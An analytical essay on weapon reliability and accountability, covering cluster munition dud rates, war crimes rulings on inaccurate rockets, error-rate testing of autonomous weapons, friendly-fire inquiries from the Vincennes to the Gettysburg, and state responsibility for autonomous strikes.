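In May 2008, more than 90 governments agreed on the text of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, after negotiations that Norway had started in 2007. Some of them had wanted to exempt bomblets with self-destruct mechanisms, or any munition with a dud rate below 1 percent. King and colleagues published their study of the M85 five months before the final talks. It weakened the case for both exemptions, because the M85 had a self-destruct mechanism and a dud rate of about 1 percent in tests.

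A limit on the dud rate would also have been almost impossible to enforce. Governments would have had to agree on the ground, weather, shell age and charge strength for each test, and few publish such details. They would also have had to decide whether an average was enough. Britain's defence ministry once combined a test result of 2.3 percent with another of 0.74 percent and announced an overall rate of 1.9 percent. Mark Hiznay of Human Rights Watch said that after every use of cluster munitions, people hear that failure rates were higher than anticipated. He argued that "a comprehensive prohibition is inherently stronger than a purely technical solution" (Common Dreams, *Cluster Bomb Treaty's Moral Force May Deter US*, 2008).

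One drawback of the ban was that the United States, Russia, China, Israel, India and Pakistan all stayed out. American officials said at the time that they preferred "technological fixes", and argued that armies without cluster munitions would fire more ordinary shells and rockets and destroy more infrastructure. A treaty that limited the dud rate instead might have attracted some of these governments. But the American retreat in 2017 suggests that they would have abandoned the limit once it became inconvenient.

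The convention exempts some weapons that scatter submunitions, based on their design rather than on test results. Such a weapon must contain fewer than ten submunitions, each weighing more than four kilograms and able to detect and engage a single target. Each submunition must also have electronic devices to destroy or deactivate itself. The negotiators therefore treated a submunition's ability to find its own target as a safeguard against scattering explosives over everything in the area, but many campaigners now regard that ability as the main danger of autonomous weapons.

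Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 6 March 2025, six months after giving notice. A July 2026 paper for the convention's review conference describes this as the first withdrawal from any humanitarian treaty that prohibits a whole class of weapons (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2026). At least 47 countries condemned the withdrawal (Human Rights Watch, *Cluster Munitions*, 2025), and 111 countries remained in the convention (Cluster Munition Monitor, *Major Findings*, 2025).

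In its notice, Lithuania cited "significant advancements" in cluster munitions since 2008 and self-destruct mechanisms that "minimize humanitarian concerns". Norwegian People's Aid, which had helped to produce the M85 study, republished it in reply and denied that any new design changed the study's conclusions. The charity is hardly neutral, but the last claim that a new fuze worked in war turned out badly, so anyone who makes another should have to prove it. Lithuania's better argument is that it borders Russian territory, and that Russia, which never joined the convention, has used cluster munitions throughout its war in Ukraine.

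Better fuzes would solve only part of the problem. In 2025 cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people, according to Mines Action Canada (2026). The attacks themselves caused 946 of these casualties, and duds and other remnants caused 117. Most of the recorded harm came from weapons that hit the wrong place or too large an area.

### How inaccurate is too inaccurate?

The First Additional Protocol prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which include attacks with a weapon that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective". It does not specify how accurate a weapon must be. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered this question in two cases from the war in Croatia but set no general numerical standard.

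On 2 and 3 May 1995, Croatian Serb forces fired M-87 Orkan rockets into Zagreb, killing seven people and injuring about two hundred. Their leader, Milan Martić, had ordered the attack after Croatian troops captured territory from them. The rockets were unguided, and each carried 288 bomblets. The launchers stood about 50 kilometres away, at the limit of the rockets' range. According to the evidence at trial, a rocket fired from there could miss its target by about 1,000 metres in any direction, and its bomblets would cover about two hectares.

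A circle with a radius of 1,000 metres covers 314 hectares. If a rocket were equally likely to land anywhere inside it, the chance of its bomblets covering a particular building would be about 0.6 percent. Real rockets land more often near the middle, so the chance would have been somewhat higher, but still very low.

Martić's lawyers argued that Zagreb contained military targets, including the defence ministry. In 2007 the trial chamber held that this made no difference, because a rocket fired from that distance could not hit a specific target. It called the Orkan an indiscriminate weapon and took its use against a densely populated city as evidence that Martić meant to attack civilians. It sentenced him to 35 years in prison, and the appeals chamber upheld the sentence in 2008. The finding depended on the weapon, the range and the city together, so firing the same rocket from much closer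 at a tank column in an empty valley might have been lawful.

Ante Gotovina was a Croatian general whose artillery shelled Knin and other towns held by Croatian Serbs in August 1995. At his trial, the chamber had to decide whether the gunners had aimed at military targets and missed, or had aimed at the towns. It assumed that a shell landing within 200 metres of a military target had probably been meant for that target. It treated shells that landed farther away as evidence of an unlawful attack, and in 2011 it sentenced Gotovina to 24 years in prison.

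In November 2012 the appeals chamber rejected the 200-metre standard because the trial judges had neither explained where it came from nor tied it to the evidence. The trial judges had also applied the same distance to every town, even though the guns had fired from different ranges and the judges had heard that wind, air temperature and shell speed all affect accuracy. All five appeal judges agreed that this was an error. Three of them then acquitted Gotovina, while the other two objected that the rest of the evidence still mattered. One of the two, Fausto Pocar, complained that the majority never said what the right standard would have been.

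Pocar had a point, because judges now know that they cannot invent a margin of error but have no agreed way of working one out. In Martić's case the 1,000-metre figure was for the rocket used, at the range it was fired, while in Gotovina's the 200-metre figure was not for any particular weapon. Anyone who claims that a munition strayed because of a malfunction, as at the Nuseirat water point, therefore needs a margin of error for that type of munition at that range.

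### Testing a weapon that picks its own targets

An autonomous weapon can strike exactly where it aims and still hit the wrong thing. For example, a drone may hit a school bus because its software mistook the bus for an army lorry. A figure for miss distance, like the one in Martić's case, does not measure this kind of error. Testers need to know how often the weapon attacks objects it should leave alone, and how often it overlooks those it should attack.

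The obvious place to limit how often a weapon may fail is a weapons review, a state's legal check of a new weapon before it is used. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances, but it does not specify a test procedure or a maximum error rate. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons anyway. Each state carries out its own reviews, and no outside body checks them or requires their publication.

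States have also not agreed on a confidence level, which is how sure testers must be that a weapon's true error rate is no higher than the one they claim. Suppose a target-selecting weapon completes 300 trials without an error. A weapon with a true error rate of 1 percent would do this about one time in twenty, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049. At the usual confidence level of 95 percent, testers could therefore conclude only that the true rate is below about 1 percent.

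The same 300 trials support different claims at different levels of confidence. A reviewer who accepts 90 percent confidence can say that the error rate is below 0.8 percent, while one who requires 99 percent can say only that it is below about 1.5 percent. Neither breaks any rule. Stricter limits on the failure rate also require many more trials. King and colleagues calculated that showing a failure rate below 0.1 percent at 95 percent confidence takes 2,995 trials with no failures, or 4,742 with one.

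These calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred pictures of one field on one sunny afternoon are closer to a single trial, and the result can be worthless if conditions in use differ from the test data, a problem called distribution shift. Software updates, which the Patriot needed repeatedly, also cause difficulty, because testers would strictly have to start counting again after each change to a trained targeting system.

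A required score can also tempt a maker to choose convenient data. Janssens and Middeldorp (2026), in *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing*, imagine an army that buys radar software on condition that it detects small drones with at least 85 percent accuracy. The manufacturer trains it only on data from clear, dry weather, and an employee adjusts the data until the score is high enough. In a hailstorm the system triggers too early, and the base is destroyed. Janssens and Middeldorp propose that makers register the design of their tests in advance, so that nobody can quietly change it to improve the result. Their example is invented, so it doesn't show how common such cheating is. Test conditions can also inflate a score without any cheating, as flat gravel did at Hjerkinn.

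Even an honest and accurate error rate can mislead. Imagine a drone that scans 1,000 objects, 10 of which are lawful targets. It detects 95 percent of the lawful targets and wrongly attacks 1 percent of everything else. Assume also that it has enough ammunition to attack whatever it selects. On average it attacks:

- 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 lawful targets
- 0.01 × 990 = 9.9 other objects

About 51 percent of the weapon's attacks are therefore against the wrong object, even though its maker could truthfully call it 99 percent accurate. Wrong objects outnumber lawful targets 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many wrong attacks. The share of wrong attacks would fall to about 9 percent if 100 of the 1,000 objects were lawful targets, and rise to about 91 percent if only one were.

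In the original example, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.05 percent to bring the share of wrong attacks down to 5 percent. Showing the lower rate at 95 percent confidence would take about 6,000 trials without a false alarm. Few armies are likely to run that many realistic trials for each kind of terrain, and a cheap drone whose design changes every few months may be obsolete before they finish.

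The proportion of lawful targets depends on where and when people use the weapon. An officer who sends this drone against a tank column in the desert can expect mostly correct attacks, and the mistaken ones may hit only rocks. If the officer sends it along a road full of refugees, he or she should expect it to kill many civilians. The software performs the same way in both cases, as specified, so "malfunction" would be the wrong word for the second attack. The reasoning in Martić's case suggests that the second attack would be indiscriminate.

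### Is it enough to make fewer errors than soldiers?

Many supporters of autonomous weapons reject a fixed limit. They argue that soldiers also kill the wrong people, yet nobody prohibits armies from using soldiers. In their view, if a weapon makes fewer mistakes than soldiers would in the same attack, banning it would lead to more civilian deaths. Its error rate therefore only needs to be lower than the human one, even if it is well above zero.

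The argument has force because soldiers get tired and frightened, and some want revenge. A machine does not have to shoot first to save its own life, so it can wait for a clearer view. *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) challenges the common claim that machines can never comply with the law of war because they lack human understanding and compassion. It would be strange for the law to require compassion if those without it killed fewer civilians.

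The philosopher Nathan Wood argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that no weapon has a single reliability score. A rifle jams more often in a sandy desert than in a forest, and less often if a trained marine keeps it clean. In his view, we should therefore ask how reliable a weapon is for a particular task in the hands of a particular user. He thinks the right comparison is between people who use an autonomous weapon and people who do the same job without one, rather than between machines and soldiers. The first group includes the crews who maintain the weapon and decide where to send it.

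Wood's best example is the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on the strongest radio source in its search area and generally cannot tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. If a crew fires it where both are present, it may well destroy the civilian one. The missile has then worked reliably, and the people who used it in the wrong place are at fault. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), by Wood, Robbins and colleagues, similarly argues that critics of military AI should examine particular systems, because an objection to one may not apply to another.

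Wood's approach, which treats reliability as dependent on the task, the place and the crew, is more convincing than any universal percentage, and it agrees with the evidence from the M85 and the ruling on the Orkan. But it makes outside scrutiny harder, because an army can answer any bad test result by saying that its own crews would do better. The approach works only if armies record the conditions for which they have tested a weapon and then use it only in those conditions.

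Data on human soldiers are also mostly missing. Calculating a soldier's false alarm rate requires knowing how often soldiers looked at a civilian and correctly held their fire. Armies record shots, and sometimes casualties, but hardly ever decisions not to shoot. Researchers could measure these decisions in exercises, but exercises have the same weakness as the gravel at Hjerkinn, because soldiers behave differently when they know nobody is shooting back. A claim that a weapon outperforms human soldiers may therefore compare a laboratory figure for the weapon with a guess about the soldiers.

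An average error rate also doesn't show whether errors are likely to happen together. Suppose that a hundred soldiers and a hundred drones each have a 1 percent chance of attacking an ambulance, so that each group attacks one on average. The soldiers mostly make separate mistakes, and after the first one an officer can warn the others. But the drones all run the same software, so if an unusual paint scheme makes one of them mistake an ambulance for an army lorry, the rest may make the same mistake. If they have no radio link, as at Zaporizhzhia, nobody can call them back.

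Cheap weapons may also lead to more attacks. If soldiers carry out 100 attacks and 5 percent hit the wrong target, that makes five wrong attacks. If drones hit the wrong target only 2 percent of the time but carry out 1,000 attacks, that makes 20. Supporters can fairly reply that people decide the number of attacks, and that extra attacks might shorten a war. But people also decided how many bomblets to fire, and the low failure rate per bomblet made it easy to overlook how many an army would use.

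An attack would not be lawful merely because the weapon errs less often than soldiers do, since the duty to take precautions depends on what is feasible, not on the average soldier's error rate. Suppose that soldiers alone choose the wrong target in 5 percent of attacks, a drone alone in 2 percent, and a drone whose operator confirms each target in 1 percent. The drone alone does better than the soldiers, but if the operator's check is feasible, the attacker has to include it. An army could argue that the check isn't feasible because enemy jamming cuts the link to the operator, or because checking would take too long to stop an incoming missile. Those are serious arguments in some battles, but they would be hard to make when the target is a filling station that has stood in the same place for years.

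## Whom do friendly-fire inquiries blame?

A human check on each target helps only if the person checking has the right information and uses it. Air defence crews usually check before they fire, but have still shot down an airliner and aircraft from their own side. Armed forces investigate these cases closely, partly because the dead are often their own people and partly because the ship or battery that fired holds most of the evidence.

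### An airliner that the radar tracked correctly

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, which was flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. This was not friendly fire, but the inquiry is unusually useful because Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led it, could check the crew's testimony almost second by second against tapes from Aegis, the ship's system of radar, computers and missiles. The tapes recorded what the radar had measured and which buttons many of the crew had pressed. Fogarty's findings and his superiors' comments on them appear in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

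The airliner took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, which was also a military airfield where Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters. The Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats. About three minutes after takeoff, a round jammed in one of the ship's guns, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other gun pointed at the boats. Books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the control room.

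The crew's first mistake was to attribute a military radio signal to the airliner. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a coded signal to an aircraft, and a transponder on board replies with a code. Flight 655 replied throughout in Mode III, which civilian aircraft use. But the sailor in charge of identification also saw a Mode II code, which is military and which the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. He had selected the airliner on his console as it took off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. His IFF reader did not follow a selected aircraft, so it kept receiving signals from near the airport while the airliner flew away. The Mode II code probably came from a military plane on the ground, which the reader could pick up because the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far.

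He announced that the aircraft was an F-14, and most of the control room accepted it. An officer had a sailor check the published schedule for the flight, but he missed it, partly because the room was dark, the time zones differed and the flight had left late, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-020-1*. Another officer jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft. The captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to show that he had heard.

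Rogers held his fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, although he had told his superior that he meant to shoot at that distance. From about 15 miles, a petty officer reported again and again that it was descending towards the ship, and by the end he was shouting. The tapes show that it never descended:

| Moment | Altitude on the ship's tapes | Altitude a crew member remembered |
|---|---|---|
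| 15 nautical miles from the ship | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| During the engagement | 12,000 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Missile impact | 13,500 feet | 7,000 feet |

Several sailors remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. Fogarty traced one of these memories to the airliner's real altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the plane was falling into the sea.

The officer Rogers trusted for advice on air threats passed on reports that the aircraft was descending. He did not look at the display in front of him, which would have shown it climbing, and explained that he "had no reason to doubt" the men who made the reports. Rogers turned the firing key about seven minutes after the radar first detected the airliner and less than four minutes after he learned of a possible threat. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, meaning that sailors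 who already believed an attack was coming unconsciously distorted the data to match. The frigate USS Sides, which was not fighting the gunboats, tracked the same aircraft, and its captain judged it harmless.

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had "functioned as designed", and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. He also found that Rogers had acted prudently on what he had heard, that no American had been negligent, and that the Navy should discipline nobody. General George Crist, who headed US forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal and sent the adviser a letter of censure. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought this report was unlikely to have decided whether Rogers fired. He mainly blamed Iran, for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. On his recommendation, the defense secretary withdrew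 the letter.

Crowe had a stake in the outcome. He had given the public the first account of the shootdown, saying the plane was diving, outside its air corridor and flying at more than 500 miles per hour. All three details were wrong, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported. A finding of negligence would also have weakened the government's later claim of mistaken self-defence and its position when victims' families sued in the Koohi case.

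A system can work as designed and still be poorly designed. The large screens that Rogers watched could not show an aircraft's altitude in real time, so he relied on people to read it out. Fogarty suggested displaying altitude on those screens and making the IFF reader follow the selected aircraft. Both changes would fix design flaws, yet the official conclusion was that the machine had worked and the people had made mistakes. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the Pentagon planned to change the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests.

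### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a few days into the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing its pilot and navigator. The same type of system had failed to fire at Dhahran in 1991.

The crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their radar screen displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

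The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises a British board of inquiry's findings. The Patriot's computer recognised missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its programmers had based the criteria for anti-radiation missiles on the many types available worldwide, which made the criteria so broad that a Tornado descending to land met them. The board thought the programmers should have narrowed the criteria to the weapons Iraq was known to have.

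Two kinds of IFF might have saved the aircraft. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power, that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery could also have used a simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft carried, but nobody had loaded the codes. They might not have helped, because a power failure could have disabled the whole transponder. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had little information about the wider airspace.

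The board listed eight contributory factors, including training that taught Patriot crews to fire early and "to trust the Patriot system". If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the board found that the crew had followed its rules, and none of the board's published recommendations concerned punishment. Caplin (2004), the minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said that "no single cause was to blame".

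On 2 April, ten days after the Tornado was lost, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to his carrier in an F/A-18 (The Register, 2004). In another incident, a Patriot wrongly tracked an American fighter, whose pilot bombed the radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, examined all three incidents. Its full report is classified, so the public knows less about how White was killed than about how the Tornado's crew was killed. In the public summary, the board concluded that Patriots had operated with too much autonomy and that their crews should have had a larger role in choosing targets, as SpaceNews reported. It also criticised poor identification systems and the failure to combine data from different sensors.

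The Army already knew about these problems. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) describes a July 2003 briefing in which the Army acknowledged that exercises had already shown Patriot units identifying too few aircraft. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, traced the problem to tests in the early 1990s. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the board called it "not exactly a surprise" and was "puzzled" that nobody had had the resolve to fix it. This criticism is harsher than anything the British board wrote about the crew, but it covers many officials over more than ten years and singles out none of them.

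The briefing also recommended operating Patriots manually and avoiding "autonomous fire units", meaning batteries that work without a link to their headquarters, as the one in Kuwait nearly did. The term does not refer to weapons that select their own targets, although a battery in automatic mode can come close to that.

### When people trust the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence. It can make people act on a false alarm, or overlook a danger because no alarm has sounded. An inquiry that finds automation bias has not established who is at fault, because the bias may come from the operator or from the people who trained the operator and designed the screen.

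The Tornado shootdown is a weaker example of automation bias than it first appears, because a biased person ignores other evidence and the crew that fired had hardly any. They had an alarm, no IFF reply, a poor radio connection and a minute to decide. If they trusted the computer too much, they did so because the Army had taught them to.

Their trust also had some basis. Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in that war. Adding the two aircraft makes eleven hits, of which two, or 18 percent, were friendly fire. That rate led an Army general to request a separate study from the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. A crew might accept odds of nine in eleven when the alternative is to be hit. But the nine correct shots were at ballistic missiles, which fly differently from aircraft, so they were weak evidence that an alarm for an anti-radiation missile was real. The sky was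 also full of coalition aircraft, which made a false alarm more likely, as with the drone that scans 1,000 objects.

On the Vincennes, by contrast, the computer had the right altitude, but officers believed their shipmates instead. A crew with more automation bias might not have shot down the airliner. Telling crews to trust the machine less would therefore not have helped Flight 655, while telling them to trust it more would have made the Tornado's loss more likely. Crews needed to know which of the machine's outputs were reliable, and under what conditions.

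### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The two airmen in the first jet ejected just before the missile struck, and rescuers picked them up. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. The Navy released a redacted investigation in December 2025, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes it at length.

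The Gettysburg was an Aegis cruiser, like the Vincennes, and was in charge of the group's air defence. The Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, were attacking the ships with drones and cruise missiles, and had responded to American air strikes sooner than the crew expected. The cruiser had rejoined the group a few days earlier. It had spent seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier and had taken no part in planning the strikes.

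The cruiser's equipment was in poor shape. Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks and failed for about three hours that evening. The IFF system had several intermittent faults, including out-of-date returns on the screen. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* mentions an account in which the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average. A radar plane overhead also had radar trouble, and the cruiser had reduced its own radar coverage to let a helicopter land.

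The sailors on watch did not know the IFF system was failing. They believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets appeared as "unknown", according to Air Force Times. The crew took them for cruise missiles, and the captain decided to fire. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer supervising the battle for the strike group took almost five minutes to order a ceasefire, though by then the Gettysburg had fired both missiles.

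Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that the investigators found the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". They counted the many recorded faults against him instead of accepting them as an excuse, writing that he had the ability "to have understood and mitigated" both the bad equipment and his crew's lack of skill. The Washington Times (2025) adds that the crew should have known from "multiple data points" that the aircraft were friendly.

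The logic is sound. Suppose, for illustration, that ten friendly jets approach the carrier for every enemy missile, and that a missile never answers an IFF query. If the system works well and only 2 percent of friendly jets fail to answer, a silent object is a missile about 83 percent of the time. If faults keep half of the friendly jets from answering, the figure falls to about 17 percent. An officer therefore can't judge how strongly silence suggests a missile without knowing how well the equipment is working, and on the Gettysburg it had been working badly for weeks.

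But the captain could not repair the software. A Navy official told reporters that part of the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and another put the cost of correcting Aegis deficiencies since the shootdown at more than $55 million. The captain could have told his crew about the faults and insisted on a further check before firing. It is less clear how much this would have helped, since the ship was under attack and its crew had hardly worked with the carrier's pilots.

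Public accounts of the shootdown focused more on people than on machines. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes it to a lack of joint training, cohesion and "forceful backup", which means crew members speaking up when something looks wrong. It does not mention the IFF or Link 16 faults. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) even states that no mechanical failures contributed, which is hard to reconcile with the passages TWZ quotes.

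It is also hard to tell who was punished for the mistake. Captain Justin Hodges left command of the Gettysburg in January 2025. Air Force Times writes that the Navy relieved him, but The Washington Times notes that he had completed a standard two-year tour and that the redacted report doesn't state whether he was removed for cause. By contrast, the Navy stated plainly that it had removed the Truman's captain after a collision. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" in the strike group, but the Navy announced no penalty for him. Officials said they had taken action against others but refused to give details. One told reporters, "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world," according to Task & Purpose.

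### Friendly fire in the 2026 war with Iran

On 2 March 2026, days after the war with Iran began, Kuwaiti air defences apparently shot down three American F-15Es. All six crew members ejected safely (Abraham, *Iran war*, 2026). No inquiry findings were public by early December, so it is unclear whether a faulty transponder, a wrong classification or a hasty officer was responsible.

According to the military's preliminary finding, issued before the full investigation was complete, another American aircraft shot down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. The F-16's pilot ejected. Two days later the Pentagon announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting" (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). The new term could cover a pilot's misjudgement or a computer's misclassification, and it omits that the victims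 were on the same side.

### Do inquiries blame whoever is nearest?

The inquiries divided the causes very differently:

| Shootdown | Machine | Crew | Commander | Organisation | Known discipline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Worked as designed | Misreported data under stress | Acted prudently | Displays and flight information needed improvement; Iran shared the blame | None; letter of censure withdrawn |
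| Tornado, 2003 | Criteria too broad; aircraft's IFF faulty | Followed their rules | No finding against an individual | Poor training, planning and communications | None in the published findings |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Poor identification; too much autonomy | Too small a role | No finding in the public summary | Left a known problem unsolved | None in the public summary |
| F/A-18, 2024 | IFF and Link 16 faulty | Skipped procedures; did not speak up | "Neither reasonable nor prudent" | Too little joint training; risk misjudged | Captain left; the rest is secret |

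The Navy cleared Rogers, whose system was working, and blamed the captain of the Gettysburg, whose system was failing, even though a failing system might seem the better excuse. Foreseeability explains part of the difference. Crist held that Rogers could not reasonably have foreseen how his team would break down, whereas the Gettysburg's faults had been causing trouble for weeks. A less flattering explanation is that in 1988 the dead were foreigners and the Navy could put part of the blame on an enemy, while in 2024 it had fired on its own pilots. Two cases are too few to show which explanation matters more.

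Critics often object that all such inquiries blame the nearest human because nobody can punish a machine. The Vincennes case gives this objection some support. Navy leaders had feared for the reputation of Aegis, according to Time's *Blaming men not machines*, and the finding that it worked as designed protected an expensive programme. After the Gettysburg shootdown, officials praised the companies behind Aegis for correcting its software quickly, but said nothing about holding them responsible for the defects. In both cases the Navy was investigating itself and had reason to prefer a finding of human error to one of a fault in equipment it had bought for many ships.

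But the objection fails for the Tornado. The British board blamed the criteria, the training and the missing equipment rather than the Patriot crew, who were nearest to the trigger. In the Gettysburg case, the sailors at the consoles were nearest, but investigators placed most of the blame on the captain, who had authority over how the ship used its faulty systems.

That is also the best reply to the objection. Command includes knowing what is wrong with one's equipment, so when a captain relies on a failing system and fires, the error is human as well as technical. But this reply works only for faults that the captain could have discovered and allowed for, and it applies equally to senior officers who knew of the faults and sent the ship anyway. An inquiry that names the captain and hides what happened to everyone else gives people reason to suspect that it stopped too early. The pilots'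 squadron seems to have felt this. Investigators found that aircrew were upset by an apparent "lack of accountability", and gave this as a reason why accounts of the shootdown had leaked onto social media.

### When nobody decides on the shot

Each inquiry with a published sequence of events relied on establishing what the person who fired had known and asking whether firing was reasonable on that information. With an autonomous weapon, nobody decides on the individual shot, so nobody knows anything about it beforehand. This was already possible when Rogers was deciding about Flight 655. One of the Vincennes's short-range guns was in automatic anti-aircraft mode, with a "hold fire" setting to keep it from shooting.

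The method can still work if investigators apply it to earlier decisions. If the Patriot had fired at the Tornado automatically, most of the British board's eight factors would still apply, including the broad criteria, the missing codes, the faulty transponder and the flight route. Investigators would lose only the questions about the crew's last minute. They could still ask who had approved the criteria, who had switched on the automatic mode with many friendly aircraft in the air, and what those people knew about false alarms.

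That minute can matter. The Tornado might have survived if the crew had waited, and a fully automatic battery would have had no one who could choose to wait. But Flight 655 might have survived if the radar data had gone straight to a computer with sensible rules for firing. Taking people out of the final decision removes some errors and some chances to correct them, and these cases are too few to show which effect is larger. In his preface to CNAS's *Patriot Wars* (2017), a study of automation in the Patriot, Paul Scharre argued that the US military could draw on decades of experience as it adopts more sophisticated autonomous systems.

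Evidence would be a bigger problem. The British board could examine the Patriot's criteria and conclude that they were too broad, but a trained neural network has no list of criteria to examine, only a very large set of numbers. Fogarty also had tapes from a ship that survived, whereas an attack drone usually destroys its own records when it explodes.

A commander who uses autonomous weapons would have to do more to meet the standard that the Navy applied to the Gettysburg's captain. A captain with unreliable IFF can call the carrier before firing and ask whether its jets are still in the air. A commander with a drone that has no radio link has to allow for its faults before launch, by choosing a place and time where it is unlikely to hit the wrong target, or by not launching it.

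## Does a state answer for harm it did not intend?

A military inquiry looks for people who did something wrong, and it may find none. But in a claim by one state against another, the state facing the claim answers if it broke a rule that bound it, which it can do even when nobody in its service meant any harm.

### Two conditions and no general rule on fault

The rules come mostly from the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The text is not a treaty, but courts accept much of it as custom that binds all states. Under the articles, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it, meaning that the law counts the conduct as the state's own, and breaches one of its international obligations.

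Neither element requires intention or carelessness. The Commission wrote general rules on responsibility and left the content of each obligation to the treaty or custom that creates it. Some obligations do include a state of mind, as with genocide, which requires an intent to destroy a group. Where an obligation has no such requirement, according to the commentary, "it is only the act of a State that matters". So a state isn't automatically liable for every accident, but it can't escape liability merely by showing that the harm was accidental.

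A state can also answer for failing to act. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania knew, or must have known, that they were there and had warned nobody. A moored mine is about the simplest weapon that strikes without a person choosing the target, since it explodes against whatever touches it.

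Any state, not only the one harmed, may invoke a breach of the basic rules of humanitarian law, because those rules protect an interest that all states share, according to Zigane in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?* States may also respond with lawful measures such as halting exports of weapons or components. Zigane adds that they seldom do, because of alliances and the arms trade.

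### Whose act is the strike?

Attribution is easy for an ordinary artillery shell. Under Article 4 of the Commission's text, the conduct of any state organ is the state's own, and the armed forces are a state organ. This holds even if the gunners exceeded their orders.

Boutin writes in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that software that picks targets complicates the question. The Commission wrote throughout about what human beings do or fail to do, and Boutin infers that some human conduct must have helped to cause the breach. An operator who could not influence the machine may have done nothing that helped to cause it.

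Boutin traces a state's responsibility to human decisions made before the weapon fires. When an air defence system fires in automatic mode, the conduct that counts is the decision to deploy it and set its limits. When an operator approves targets faster than anyone could assess them, it may be the decision to adopt the system. The link to any person might become too weak only with a hypothetical future machine that has developed beyond human control. She considers treating such a machine as something that acts on the state's instructions, but worries that this would support claims that machines are moral agents.

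Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, thinks the difficulty is imaginary. She relies on Roberto Ago, the Italian jurist whose reports shaped the rules on attribution. Ago called attribution a "normative" operation, meaning that the law assigns conduct to a state because of the role of the person who acted, without tracing physical causes. On this view, if soldiers attack with a weapon, the attack is the state's act, whatever happened inside the weapon. Gaeta also finds Boutin's argument inconsistent, because if the decision to deploy is a sufficient link for an automatic air defence system, it should be sufficient for a more advanced machine too.

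A third account treats the commander's decision as the state's act. Pacholska (2022) notes in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* that humanitarian law addresses those who plan or decide upon an attack. A commander who cannot foresee that a weapon will attack only lawful targets breaks the law by launching it, and the state is responsible because the commander is one of its organs.

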